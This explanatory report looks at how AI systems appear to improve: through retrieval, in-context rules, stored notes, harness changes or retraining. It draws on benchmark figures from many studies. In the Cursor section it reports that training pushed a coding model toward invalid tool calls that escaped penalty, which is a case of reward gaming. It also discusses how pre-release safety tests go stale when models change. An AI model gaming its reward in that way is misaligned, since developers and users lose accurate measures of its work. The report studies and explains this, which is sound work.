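# Self-improvement claims for AI systems: retrieving new information versus gaining new abilities

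## What can change in an AI system, and what counts as improvement

Self-improvement in artificial intelligence means that a system gets better at its tasks through its own activity. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1966 that machines able to design more capable machines could set off an "intelligence explosion", and in 1987 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a learning scheme in which a program would produce altered versions of itself and test them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey Schmidhuber co-wrote, traces the idea from there to today's assistants and agents, which run on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to generate text.

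A chatbot may answer better this month because it found a web page, because it reread a note from an earlier conversation, because somebody rewrote the software around it, or because its underlying model went through more training. People call all four self-improvement, though they are very different events. Telling them apart requires knowing the parts of the system.

### The parts of a deployed system

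A model's *weights* are the numbers inside it, often many billions, that determine how it responds to any input. They change only through training or direct editing. Most models in wide use are *frozen*, meaning their weights stay the same while people use them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy.

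The *context* is the text a model receives for one answer, including instructions, documents and notes. An *external store* is a set of files or a database outside the model whose text or code can be added to the context. The *harness* (many researchers say "scaffold") is the program around the model: its prompts, its tools, its rules for reading and writing memory, and the code that determines what happens next.

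A deployed system is then a state with three parts, *S* = (*W*, *M*, *H*), for weights, external store and harness. An answer comes about in two steps:

context = *H*(question, *M*)

answer ~ P(answer | question, context; *W*)

The harness first assembles the context, using the store. The model then assigns a probability to every possible answer, given the question and the context, and the system draws one answer from that distribution (the sign ~ means "drawn from"). For example, a user might ask a coding assistant whose training ended in January about a software library released in March. The harness searches the store, finds the library's manual, and sends the model the relevant page followed by the question. The answer can be right even though the weights contain no information about the library.

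Harnesses for harder tasks repeat this loop many times. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) defines a harness as a program that calls a fixed model repeatedly, keeps a record between calls and uses earlier answers to choose later queries. Each call still follows the formula, so as long as *W* stays fixed, any change in behaviour beyond random variation in sampling has to come from what the harness sends to the model or does with its outputs.

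Other authors divide the system slightly differently. Ren and colleagues use two parts, the weights and a scaffold that includes the memory. Harrison Chase of the software company LangChain uses three in *Continual learning for AI agents* (2026), with the coding agent Claude Code as his example. The model is one of Anthropic's Claude models, the harness is the Claude Code program, and the third part is a separate file of project instructions that a user or the agent can edit. Chase calls this third part "context". In this report, it belongs to the store and becomes context only when the harness loads it. The store gets its own letter because it is the part that one can delete without changing the program or the model, and deletion is a useful test.

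### What each change does

| Change | What becomes different | How long it lasts | Does it survive deletion of the store? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context for one answer | The text the model receives this once: a web page, a worked example, a user's correction | Until the answer or the session ends | It ends with the session in any case |
| External store | Notes, documents or saved code outside the model | Until someone deletes or overwrites the entry | No |
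| Harness | Prompts, tools, memory rules, control code | Until the next edit of the program | Yes, unless the new code relies on stored entries |
| Weights | The numbers inside the same model | Until further training or editing | Yes |
| Successor model | A separately trained model replaces the old one | Until the vendor replaces it in turn | Yes, although the old model itself never changed |

Published classifications agree on most of these rows. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) distinguishes frozen systems, systems that adapt within a session, systems that write to a store and systems whose parameters change. It leaves out new version releases because each is a one-off act by the vendor, and it puts changes to an agent's architecture in the same class as changes to the weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) ranks the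 mechanisms by persistence and risk, with risk ranging from low for picking a stored skill to very high for retraining.

The ranking by risk is partly related to how hard each change is to undo. If a stored document causes harm, someone can delete it. According to the Oxford piece, no reliable method exists for removing a harmful pattern from the weights. A vendor that saved the earlier weights can restore them, but loses whatever else the training added.

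### What a rising score can hide

A benchmark score measures the whole state *S*, so it can rise while the model's weights stay the same. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports an example from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the benchmark's official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with a summary, the score rose to 38.3% with the same weights and about a sixth of the output text.

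OpenAI had an incentive to look for settings that flattered its model, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found a similar gap with a newer model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. At the "low" reasoning effort setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%.

Changing the model and changing the harness can move a score by similar amounts. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that, on software-engineering tasks, one harness scored 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with the later Claude Opus 4, while GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the harness. Someone who saw only the two scores in either pair could not tell whether the model or the harness had changed.

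Researchers disagree about how much the harness usually matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports large gaps, including scores of 68% and 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under two harnesses. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) adds a control that such comparisons often lack. It runs the same model in the same harness twice, because a model's answers, and therefore its scores, vary randomly between runs. On the larger of its two task sets, eight of the twelve differences between harnesses were within 5 points. The two results may be compatible, since one of the harnesses in the 34-point gap was a general-purpose one. It seems likely that an unsuitable harness can hide much of what a model can do, while the choice among good coding harnesses matters less.

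Even when it is clear which part changed, the score leaves open what kind of gain it was:

- *More information.* The system has a fact it lacked, such as the manual of the March library.
- *More reliable use of an existing ability.* The system could already produce the right answer, and now does so more often.
- *A new ability.* The system solves problems that it could not solve before, even with the relevant facts in its context and many attempts.

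Greater reliability can easily be mistaken for a new ability. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 3 times in 10 before training and 8 times in 10 afterward. On a test that allows one attempt, its success rate rises from 30% to 80%. Yet before training, five independent attempts would already have had about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of including a correct solution. Researchers use the term pass@k for the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) cites Huang and colleagues, who describe self-improvement methods as "sharpening" of this kind. These methods use the probabilities that the model assigns to its own outputs as a reward, which concentrates probability on good answers.

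Which part of a system changed and whether the system gained information or an ability are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence. Retraining may add only a few facts. Adding to the store may provide more than information, since even the critics of stored memory accept that a frozen model can sometimes carry out a rule it first meets in its context.

### Assisted performance and unassisted ability

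*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) uses the example of a diary to separate two quantities that a single test score combines. A person who writes a lesson in a diary can use it only when they open the diary at the right page, while a person who has absorbed the lesson can use it anywhere.

*Assisted performance* is how well the whole system does with its store, tools and notes available. *Unassisted ability* is how well the model does when the tester withholds the material acquired since deployment. If 0 stands for the day of release and *t* for today, the two come from different draws:

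assisted: P(answer | question, *H*ₜ(question, *M*ₜ); *W*ₜ)

unassisted: P(answer | question, *H*₀(question, *M*₀); *W*ₜ)

Both lines use today's weights. In the second, the tester resets the store and the harness to their release-day versions, so only a change in the weights can affect the result. If the weights are frozen, *W*ₜ = *W*₀ and unassisted ability stays the same however many notes accumulate, though assisted performance may rise a great deal. This follows from the definitions. Finding out how much users lose in practice when the model does not change requires an experiment, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not run it on a frontier model with equal computing budgets on both sides. Whether to call the growth of the notes "learning" is a separate dispute, discussed in its own section below.

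Assisted performance can also fall. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents that had records of earlier tasks with an online service after that service had changed. These agents tended to repeat the old usage without checking. They used the old form 99% of the time when only the documentation described the change, and 69% of the time when the tool's definition showed it. An agent without such records could succeed where the experienced one failed. Having the harness read back the result of every write worked as a remedy, but it more than doubled the number of model calls. A growing store of records is therefore not evidence of improvement until someone has measured its effect on performance.

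### Two conditions for self-improvement

To say that an AI system improved itself is to claim that something lasting got better and that the system itself caused the change. Either claim can be true without the other.

The first condition excludes help that does not last beyond the session. Ren and colleagues include this condition in their definition, "persistent, endogenous adaptation", so they do not count the plans and working notes of a single task, which the system discards when the task ends. *Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) uses "self-improvement" only for training that turns a model *m*₀ into a model *m*₁, and calls reworking one response into a better one "self-refinement". But *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) counts reworking responses as a stage of self-improvement.

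To assess the second condition, it helps to ask who judges what is good or bad, who makes the change, and who decides to keep it. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on what users do with it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company collects billions of tokens (word-sized pieces of text) from user interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, runs its own tests and releases the new version, as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, edits that stayed in the users' code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These figures are modest and come from the vendor, but they describe a lasting gain, so the first condition is met.

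The second is not, because users supply the judgement and Cursor's staff and software do the rest. The staff also had to fix how cases were judged. At one stage the pipeline discarded every case with an invalid tool call, so those cases carried no penalty. Training therefore pushed the model towards making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Engineers noticed this and changed the rule.

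Ren and colleagues use a looser definition. They allow an outside training procedure to update the system, provided that the system's own activity generates the training signal. Cursor's cycle comes close to meeting this definition. The stricter definition seems more useful, because under the looser one almost any company that trains on its usage logs could claim to have a self-improving AI.

Many systems fall in between. *AskALCF* (2026) presents a support assistant for users of high-performance computers and calls it self-improving. Experts write corrections and the reasons for them, the process turns these into changes to the harness, and human reviewers approve each change before it reaches users. The weights do not change. *SIA* (2026) describes a more autonomous system, which alters both its harness and its weights without further human help once people have supplied a task description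 and a program that checks the results. At the far end, *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reserves the term in its title for a system that can keep improving itself better than its creators could. The second condition is thus a matter of degree, and a claim of self-improvement means little unless it specifies which jobs people still do.

### Forecasts and safety tests

These distinctions affect forecasts because many researchers think continual learning, or adaptation that continues after deployment, is a major capability that present systems lack. The keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) and the essay series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* both start from that view. Someone who shares it will want to know whether a new memory feature provides that capability. If only assisted performance has risen, a copy of the model without the memory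 store will have none of the gain.

The result of a safety test done before release stays valid only while users get the same model that was tested. The Oxford piece places the danger in changing weights and excludes memory features because they don't change the weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues include memory features, and the formula supports this, because a new entry in *M* can change the context, and with it the probability of a harmful answer, without changing *W*. Changing weights are still the harder problem, because there is no entry to inspect or delete. Cursor tests each version of Composer before releasing it, but at one release every five hours, an outside evaluator who needed a week would be reporting on a model more than thirty versions old.

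## Looking things up: retrieval and learning from the context

The coding assistant that looks up the manual of a new library is using *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, a name that Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system had five steps:

1. *Query.* A small neural network, the query encoder, turns the question into a list of numbers.
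2. *Search.* Another network has already done the same for every passage in the store, which was Wikipedia cut into 21 million passages of up to 100 words. The system compares the question's numbers with those of the passages.
3. *Ranking.* It keeps the 5 or 10 closest matches and gives each a share, with closer matches getting larger shares.
4. *Insertion.* It joins each of these passages to the question.
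5. *Answer.* A language model, the generator, produces an answer from the joined text.

If *x* is the question, *y* an answer and *z* a passage, the probability of the answer is

p(*y*|*x*) ≈ Σ p(*z*|*x*) · p(*y*|*x*, *z*), summed over the top-ranked passages *z*

The first factor is the passage's share, and the second is the probability that the generator produces *y* from the question and that passage. When someone adds a document that ranks high enough, the sum gains a term and the shares of the other passages shrink. The generator stays the same, so p(*y*|*x*, *z*) is unchanged for every old passage. A document that ranks too low has no effect on the answer.

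Suppose the question is who leads a certain country, and two old passages have shares of 0.6 and 0.4. The generator gives the new leader's name a probability of 0.02 with either passage, so the name's total probability is also 0.02. Someone then adds a page about the recent election. It gets a share of 0.7, which leaves 0.3 for the two old passages. If the generator gives the new name a probability of 0.9 with that page, the total rises to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 0.64.

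Most current systems put all the retrieved passages into one context instead of summing over them, but this doesn't affect which parts of the system change and which stay fixed.

Retrieval can substitute for a much larger model. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, the system answered 44.5% correctly with a generator of 400 million weights. The best model without retrieval in the comparison had 11 billion weights and answered 36.6% correctly. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, the system was still right 11.8% of the time, using what the generator had learned in training.

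### What remains without the source

Suppose a president takes office after a model's training has ended. The model's weights can't record who the new president is, so a system that answers correctly must have either found the name in its context or made a lucky guess. If it found the name in its context, it will probably go back to naming the predecessor once that information is removed.

Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leadership posts that changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, then asked the same model who held each one, using a copy of Wikipedia from each date. The model named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 copy and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 copy, but only 4% of the 2018 leaders with the 2016 copy. The model's weights were identical throughout, so the difference came from the copy of Wikipedia.

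The 4% does not reliably measure what the weights contained, because the old Wikipedia pages favoured the old names. The test also did not establish that the leaders changed after the model was trained. A better test would use material that was almost certainly absent from the model's training data and leave the context empty, as the Kalamang experiments below do.

### Agents that search repeatedly

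One search is often not enough, because the right query may depend on the results of an earlier one. A coding assistant might search for an error message, learn from the release notes that a function was renamed, and then search for the new name to find the right page of the manual.

*KARL* (2026), from Databricks AI Research, describes an agent that works in this way. At each step, the model receives its instructions, the question, and its earlier queries with their results. It then writes another query or a final answer:

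query *t* + 1 ~ P(query | question, query 1, results 1, …, query *t*, results *t*; *W*)

Each query thus depends on all the results so far, while *W* stays fixed. A search returns up to 20 passages, so the context fills up quickly. When the context passes a set length, the model summarizes the history and continues from the summary. Any detail left out of the summary is lost unless the agent finds it again.

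Databricks also trained the model to search better using reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward. The model was trained on two kinds of search task and also improved on four others. The documents supplied the facts, and the change in the weights improved how the agent looked for them. An agent that finds more answers this month than last month may therefore have better documents or a better search method. Running both versions on the same fixed collection would show whether the search method had improved.

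*KARL* uses only fixed collections for a related reason: web pages and search engines keep changing. This is a serious complication for agents that search the live web, such as OpenAI's deep research, which makes many searches and then writes a report. Such an agent may do better next month because somebody has published the answer, even though its weights, notes and harness haven't changed.

### Following a rule from the context

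Retrieved text can contain a method as well as facts. *In-context learning* means doing a new task from rules or examples in the context, without changing the model's weights. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) invented a procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, somewhat like taking a derivative. They showed the model some combinations of the procedure's rules and tested it on others. Putting the examples into the context worked better than training on them, especially when there were few examples. The experiment was preliminary, but it shows that a model can use examples in its context to handle combinations of rules that the context doesn't include.

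How well this works depends on the model. *SIEVE* (Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia, 2026) tested models on an invented shop with 30 discount rules (for example, a student who spends at least $50 gets 10% off), asking for the final price of a shopping cart. With all the rules in the context, the small model Rnj-1 8B got the exact price in 14.0% of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 4.5%. Both had all the information they needed but mostly lacked the ability to pick out the relevant rules and apply them in the right order, which has to come from the weights.

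Any gain from text in the context also disappears when that text is removed. Xu and colleagues raise this point even against the claim that in-context learning is a hidden form of training.

### Translating Kalamang from a grammar book

Kalamang is a language of Indonesian Papua that hardly appears on the web, so a model is unlikely to have learned it in training. According to *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026), Tanzer and colleagues were the first to test whether a model could translate such a language using only descriptions in its context. *Cartridges* (2025) lists their materials as a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list, and 375 sentences with English translations.

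The original result seemed to suggest that a model could learn a language by reading a grammar book. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* by splitting the book into two parts. One had the translated example sentences and word pairs, and the other had the grammatical explanations. They gave each part to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and scored 100 translations in each direction by their overlap with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

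| Material in the context | Length (tokens) | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole grammar book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book's translated examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The book's explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Examples chosen to match each word of the test sentence | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

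Most of the gain came from the examples. In translation into English, the examples alone scored as well as the whole book at less than a fifth of the length. In translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher, but Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary. Across their experiments, scores rose with the share of the test's words that appeared somewhere in the context. This correlation doesn't rule out a small contribution from the grammar. The explanations alone also scored much higher than an empty context, perhaps because they mention many Kalamang words.

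Gemini did more than look up words, however. A program that replaced each word with its closest dictionary entry scored 18.9 when translating into Kalamang and 18.2 into English, far below Gemini's scores with suitable examples. It seems that the context supplied the vocabulary and some patterns, and that the rest of Gemini's performance came from its existing skill with language.

Extra text can also make translations worse. Gemini could already translate Guarani, a South American language, to some extent. Adding a whole grammar book lowered its score from 26.6 to 22.2 for translation into Guarani and from 41.3 to 38.7 for translation into English. Grammatical information helped more with grammatical tasks. Adding a long, standardised description of grammatical features, such as word-order rules, to the book's examples raised the model's accuracy at telling real sentences from scrambled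 ones by up to 3 percentage points.

In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained models to make better use of such materials. They gave the small model Qwen3-4B dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages for various languages, and rewarded it for good translations. Kalamang was not among the training languages. With reference material in the context, the model's score for translating into Kalamang rose from 0.26 to 0.35 after training, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scoring method differs slightly from that of Aycock and colleagues.

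On Kalamang and four other languages absent from this training, the model's average score with reference material rose from 0.18 to 0.27. Without the material, its average barely changed, going from 0.13 to 0.12. The change in the weights therefore made the model better at using a dictionary and examples for new languages, but did not teach it the languages themselves.

The experiment also supports the earlier finding about grammar. In separate training runs, Šnajdr and colleagues left out one kind of material at a time. Without grammar passages, the Kalamang score fell from 0.346 to 0.332. Without example sentences it fell to 0.273, and without dictionary entries to 0.263. But Qwen3-4B is small and Gemini 1.5 Flash is old, so a much stronger model might benefit more from a grammar book.

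### Supplying information or training it in

Developers can also put new information into a model's weights by *fine-tuning* it, or training it further on new material. Which method works better depends on the task.

Retrieval works better than fine-tuning for isolated facts, especially facts that change. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ovadia and colleagues, which found retrieval particularly effective for adding facts, while fine-tuning needed a suitable training objective. Xu and colleagues also cite a 2026 comparison by Yang and colleagues, in which retrieval helped a great deal with questions that required combining recent facts from several sources, but fine-tuning on example answers had the highest accuracy overall. As the world-leaders test showed, retrieval is also easier to keep up to date, because only the documents need to be replaced.

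Putting information in the context also works better than fine-tuning when a question reverses the order in which a fact was stated. Lampinen and colleagues used descriptions of fictional celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on sentences with the name first, then gave it the description and had it choose among several names. Its accuracy was near zero because it tended to choose names that had appeared at the ends of training sentences. With the same sentences in its context, the model answered almost perfectly.

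They then tested other kinds of inference, using invented words so the model could not rely on prior knowledge. One task was to draw the conclusion from statements such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". On that task, learning from the context worked clearly better than training. Its advantage was smaller on a larger set of linked facts about 110 categories, and almost disappeared when the training material contained only one fact about a category. Mosbach and colleagues (2023) had earlier found that the two methods carried over about equally well to new kinds of data when the model and the examples were the same.

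Better training data can also remove the advantage of having documents in the context. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training documents in its context and write out reversals and other conclusions that followed from them. They added these to the training data, and the fine-tuned model then often did better than the model with the documents in its context. The model still had to make the inferences, but it made them before fine-tuning instead of when a user asked.

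For a short set of rules that a system needs again and again, training can be the better choice. Asawa and colleagues broke a rulebook into separate rules, had a model write thousands of practice questions, and generated an answer to each with only the applicable rules in the context. They then trained the model to give the same answers without any rules. If *W* stands for the old weights and *W*′ for the new ones, the aim is

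P(answer | question; *W*′) ≈ P(answer | question, applicable rules; *W*)

In the discount test, the trained version of Qwen3-8B did better with no rules in its context than the original did with all 30. Rnj-1 improved from 14.0% to 17.0%. Llama 3.1 8B, which could barely use the rules even when given them, dropped from 4.5% to 3.4%. The method trains a model to do without the rules what it can already do with them in its context, so it helps little if the model cannot use them.

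Part of the gain seems to come from leaving out irrelevant rules. The trained Qwen model reached 30% when the researchers generated the practice answers with all 30 rules in the context, compared with 36% when they included only the applicable rules. A retriever that selected the applicable rules for each customer might therefore close some of the gap without any training.

With longer texts, the advantage of training shrinks or disappears. On about 20,000 tokens of basketball trading rules, the two methods were roughly equal. On 50,000 tokens of Kalamang material, training raised the translation score from 15.9 to 24.5, but *SIEVE* is inconsistent about whether this matches or falls short of having the material in the context.

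Training also works well when a system needs one particular skill and there are plenty of examples. Šnajdr and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on correct translations, mainly from varieties of Romansh, a language of Switzerland. On the varieties it was trained on, the fine-tuned model scored 0.60 with reference material and 0.46 without it, compared with 0.34 and 0.22 for the original model. Training therefore improved the model's unassisted ability, but on the five languages outside its training, its average score with reference material fell to 0.09, half the original model's score.

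## Storing and reusing the system's own outputs

People wrote the manuals, rulebooks and grammar books in the previous section, but a system can also feed its own outputs back into its context. Within one task, a model can reread its draft and revise it. Across tasks, the harness can save notes about what the agent did and load them when a similar task comes up. The weights stay the same in both cases. Unlike a published manual, this text may contain the model's own mistakes, and the model may not detect them when it rereads the text.

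### Revising a draft within one task

*Self-Refine* (Madaan et al., 2023) introduced an early method for revising drafts. The model writes an answer, gives feedback on it, and then writes a new answer with both in its context.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) soon challenged the idea for reasoning problems. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as evidence that models often fail to correct themselves without outside feedback, such as a test result.

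Simple arithmetic shows how revision can even do harm. Let *p* be the share of drafts that are right, *f* the share of wrong drafts that revision fixes, and *d* the share of right drafts that it damages. Then

accuracy after revision = *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose a model gets 80% of its drafts right, then revises them, fixing a quarter of the wrong ones and introducing errors into a tenth of the right ones. It gains 5 points and loses 8, so its accuracy falls to 77%. A more accurate model has fewer wrong drafts to fix and more right ones to spoil. If it fixes the same share of wrong drafts, it must spoil a smaller share of right ones for revision to improve its accuracy.

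To fix a mistake deliberately, a model first has to notice it. Asadolahi and colleagues had three models answer factual questions and grade their own answers without an answer key. Even GPT-5.4, which is far stronger than any model available in 2023, marked 41% of its wrong answers as correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31%, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%. The figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers did not determine the correct answers the same way for all three.

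Asking the same model again helped little. When Asadolahi and colleagues had Haiku answer the questions several more times and compared the results, the new grades had a correlation of 0.10 with the truth (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). Telling the model to look for faults raised the correlation to 0.22, and a checker that looked up outside evidence reached 0.76. The experiment measured grading rather than revision, but it suggests that outside information matters more than having the model check again.

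### Carrying notes from one task to the next

An agent that keeps notes repeats a loop of six steps:

1. *Act.* The agent gets a task, such as finding the person who has contributed most to a software project, and clicks through the project's website until it has an answer.
2. *Judge.* A program, a user or a language model decides whether the answer was right.
3. *Write.* A model reads the record of the attempt and writes a note, such as "open the project page, click Commits, then click Contributors".
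4. *Store.* The harness adds the note to the external store.
5. *Retrieve.* When a new task arrives, the harness puts some or all of the notes into the context.
6. *Act again.* The agent works on the new task with those notes, and this attempt supplies the material for the next note.

In the notation of the first section, task number *k* goes as follows:

record*ₖ* ~ P(actions | task*ₖ*, *H*(task*ₖ*, *M*ₖ); *W*)

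*M*ₖ₊₁ = *M*ₖ + note(record*ₖ*, judgement*ₖ*)

Only the store *M* changes. The agent acts with the old notes in its context, so those notes influence the record from which the model writes the next note. A note can therefore lead to more notes of similar quality, whether good or bad.

Two systems from 2023 established the main variants. In Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, the agent writes a reflection after a failed attempt and reads it on later ones. Voyager, an agent for the game Minecraft, stores skills as programs that it can run again. Later methods differ mainly in what they store:

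| Method | What it stores | Test and model | Score before | Score with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | Step-by-step procedures from successful attempts | WebArena, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| ReasoningBank | General advice from successes and failures | WebArena (684 tasks), Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| Agentic Context Engineering | A "playbook" of advice that it revises after feedback | AppWorld, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.2% | 66.8% |

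WebArena has 812 tasks on websites such as a shop, a forum and a map service. AppWorld tests agents on simulated apps. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects the WebArena figures from published results, and *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes the AppWorld figures in a comparison. The agent with the "before" score on AppWorld already had worked examples in its context, so the 11.6-point gain is in addition to any gain from those examples.

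### The Salesforce re-evaluation

Ye and colleagues, at Salesforce AI Research, retested Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank with a newer model, GPT-5-mini, which both acted and wrote the notes. Besides WebArena, they used VisualWebArena, with 910 web tasks that require the agent to understand images, and SCUBA, with 267 web tasks in customer-management software. They ran each experiment three times because most earlier studies had reported a single run. They gave the note-writing model the benchmark's verdict on each attempt because they had found a language model's verdicts unreliable. Bugs in the benchmark's checks still occasionally marked a correct attempt as failed, which led the agent to write misleading notes.

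Earlier studies used the benchmarks' default task order. Ye and colleagues also tried two random orders on WebArena and VisualWebArena. Task order doesn't affect an agent without memory, because it handles each task separately.

| Test and order | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, default | 54.8% | 54.1% | 56.3% |
| WebArena, random order 1 | 54.8% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
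| WebArena, random order 2 | 54.8% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| VisualWebArena, default | 54.9% | 54.5% | 55.6% |
| VisualWebArena, random order 1 | 54.9% | 52.4% | 56.0% |
| VisualWebArena, random order 2 | 54.9% | 52.9% | 56.4% |
| SCUBA, default | 29.7% | 28.0% | 31.1% |

In the default order, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points on WebArena. If memory made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about 23% of such comparisons (p = 0.23). With six runs instead of three, the gain was 1.4 points and p fell to 0.07, still above the usual threshold of 0.05. In the random orders, ReasoningBank lost about 4.5 points.

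On VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank stayed slightly ahead in every order. On WebArena, however, the problem also affected models other than GPT-5-mini. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, ReasoningBank scored 51.0% in the default order and 48.0% in a random one, compared with 49.0% without memory. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the scores were 40.5% and 37.0%, compared with 40.6% without memory.

The default order matters because it starts with easy tasks. Ye and colleagues plotted the pass rate of the agent without memory, averaged over 30 tasks at a time, for three sequences of tasks. In two of them, the rate started at about 75% and later dropped below 40%. Real users don't sort their requests this way, but in these tests an agent that keeps notes builds up its store on tasks it handles well before it reaches the hard ones.

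Memory can also make results less repeatable, because a lucky or unlucky early attempt changes the notes, which affect later attempts. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, the gap between the best and worst of three runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Across both methods and all task groups, the gap grew in 17 of 24 comparisons with GPT-5-mini, though the pattern was weaker with the other two models. A gain of a few points in a single run is therefore weak evidence.

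A newer model raised the score more than the notes did. On the 684 tasks from the original ReasoningBank study, GPT-5-mini without memory scored 55.3%, slightly above the published 53.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with memory. Ye and colleagues had also improved the harness, but in their own WebArena tests without memory, GPT-5-mini beat Gemini by 5.8 points, so much of the difference probably came from the model.

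Ye and colleagues suggest that notes help weaker agents and add little to stronger ones. Their results only partly support this, since GPT-OSS-120B was the weakest of the three models and gained nothing. A third method, which lets the agent edit a folder of notes and instructions, also failed to help on a set of office tasks, where the success rate fell from 24.5% to 22.3% with GPT-OSS-120B and from 30.5% to 29.7% with GPT-5.4-mini.

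Ye and colleagues read the notes and found a lot of advice that the agent could not follow. Some of the advice was to use a website's API, its interface for programs, although the agent could only use a browser. Some was to ask the user for confirmation, but there was no user to answer, so the agent could be left waiting until time ran out. In one task, a shopper wanted something to relieve teeth grinding. The expected answer was a mouth guard from the shop, but the agent advised seeing a dentist. After learning that it had failed, it wrote a note about gathering details from patients before giving medical guidance.

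The researchers then told the note-writing model how the benchmark scored each task and which clicks had failed, and instructed it to avoid advice about APIs or user confirmation. ReasoningBank's score rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first random order and by 1.1 points in the second. Both scores were still below the agent's 54.8% without notes.

### Errors that return in new rules

Deleting a bad rule may not get rid of it. Suppose a shopping agent concludes from one success that it should always buy the cheapest match. With that rule in its context, it buys the cheapest item on the next ten tasks, and a few of those purchases happen to be right. If someone then deletes the rule, the records of the ten purchases are still in the system's memory, and a model that looks for patterns in them may write the same rule again.

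Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. It complicates the view of Ren and colleagues that changes to memory and other parts of the harness are typically easier to reverse than changes to the weights. An operator can delete one note quickly, but may also have to find every record that the note influenced.

Wang and colleagues compared different kinds of memory on household tasks in a text-based world (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and elementary science experiments (ScienceWorld). They used three open models and ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After each round they froze the store and tested the agent on held-out tasks. Averaged over all nine combinations of model and test, the final success rates were:

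- 53.5% when the store held only raw records of past attempts
- 49.0% when it held only rules drawn from those records
- 49.3% when it held both
- 59.9% when it held only raw records, and the model wrote fresh advice for each task and then discarded it

An agent without memory averaged about 41%, so every kind of memory helped overall. Memory did much better here than in the tests by Ye and colleagues. One likely reason is that the held-out tasks closely resembled the training tasks. ScienceWorld, for example, used the same 30 types of experiment in both.

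The last design, which Wang and colleagues call Anti-Persistence, gives the harness four options for each task. It can show the agent the old records directly, or have the model turn them into a pattern to imitate, a plan, or a warning based on failures. The harness mostly picks the option that has worked best on similar tasks, but sometimes tries one it has used less. The design averaged 9.3 model calls per task, compared with 9.5 for storing raw records alone.

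To find out whether discarding the advice made the difference, the researchers ran a version that kept it:

| Model and test | No memory | Advice kept | Advice discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 33.3% | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4% | 92.7% | 96.0% |
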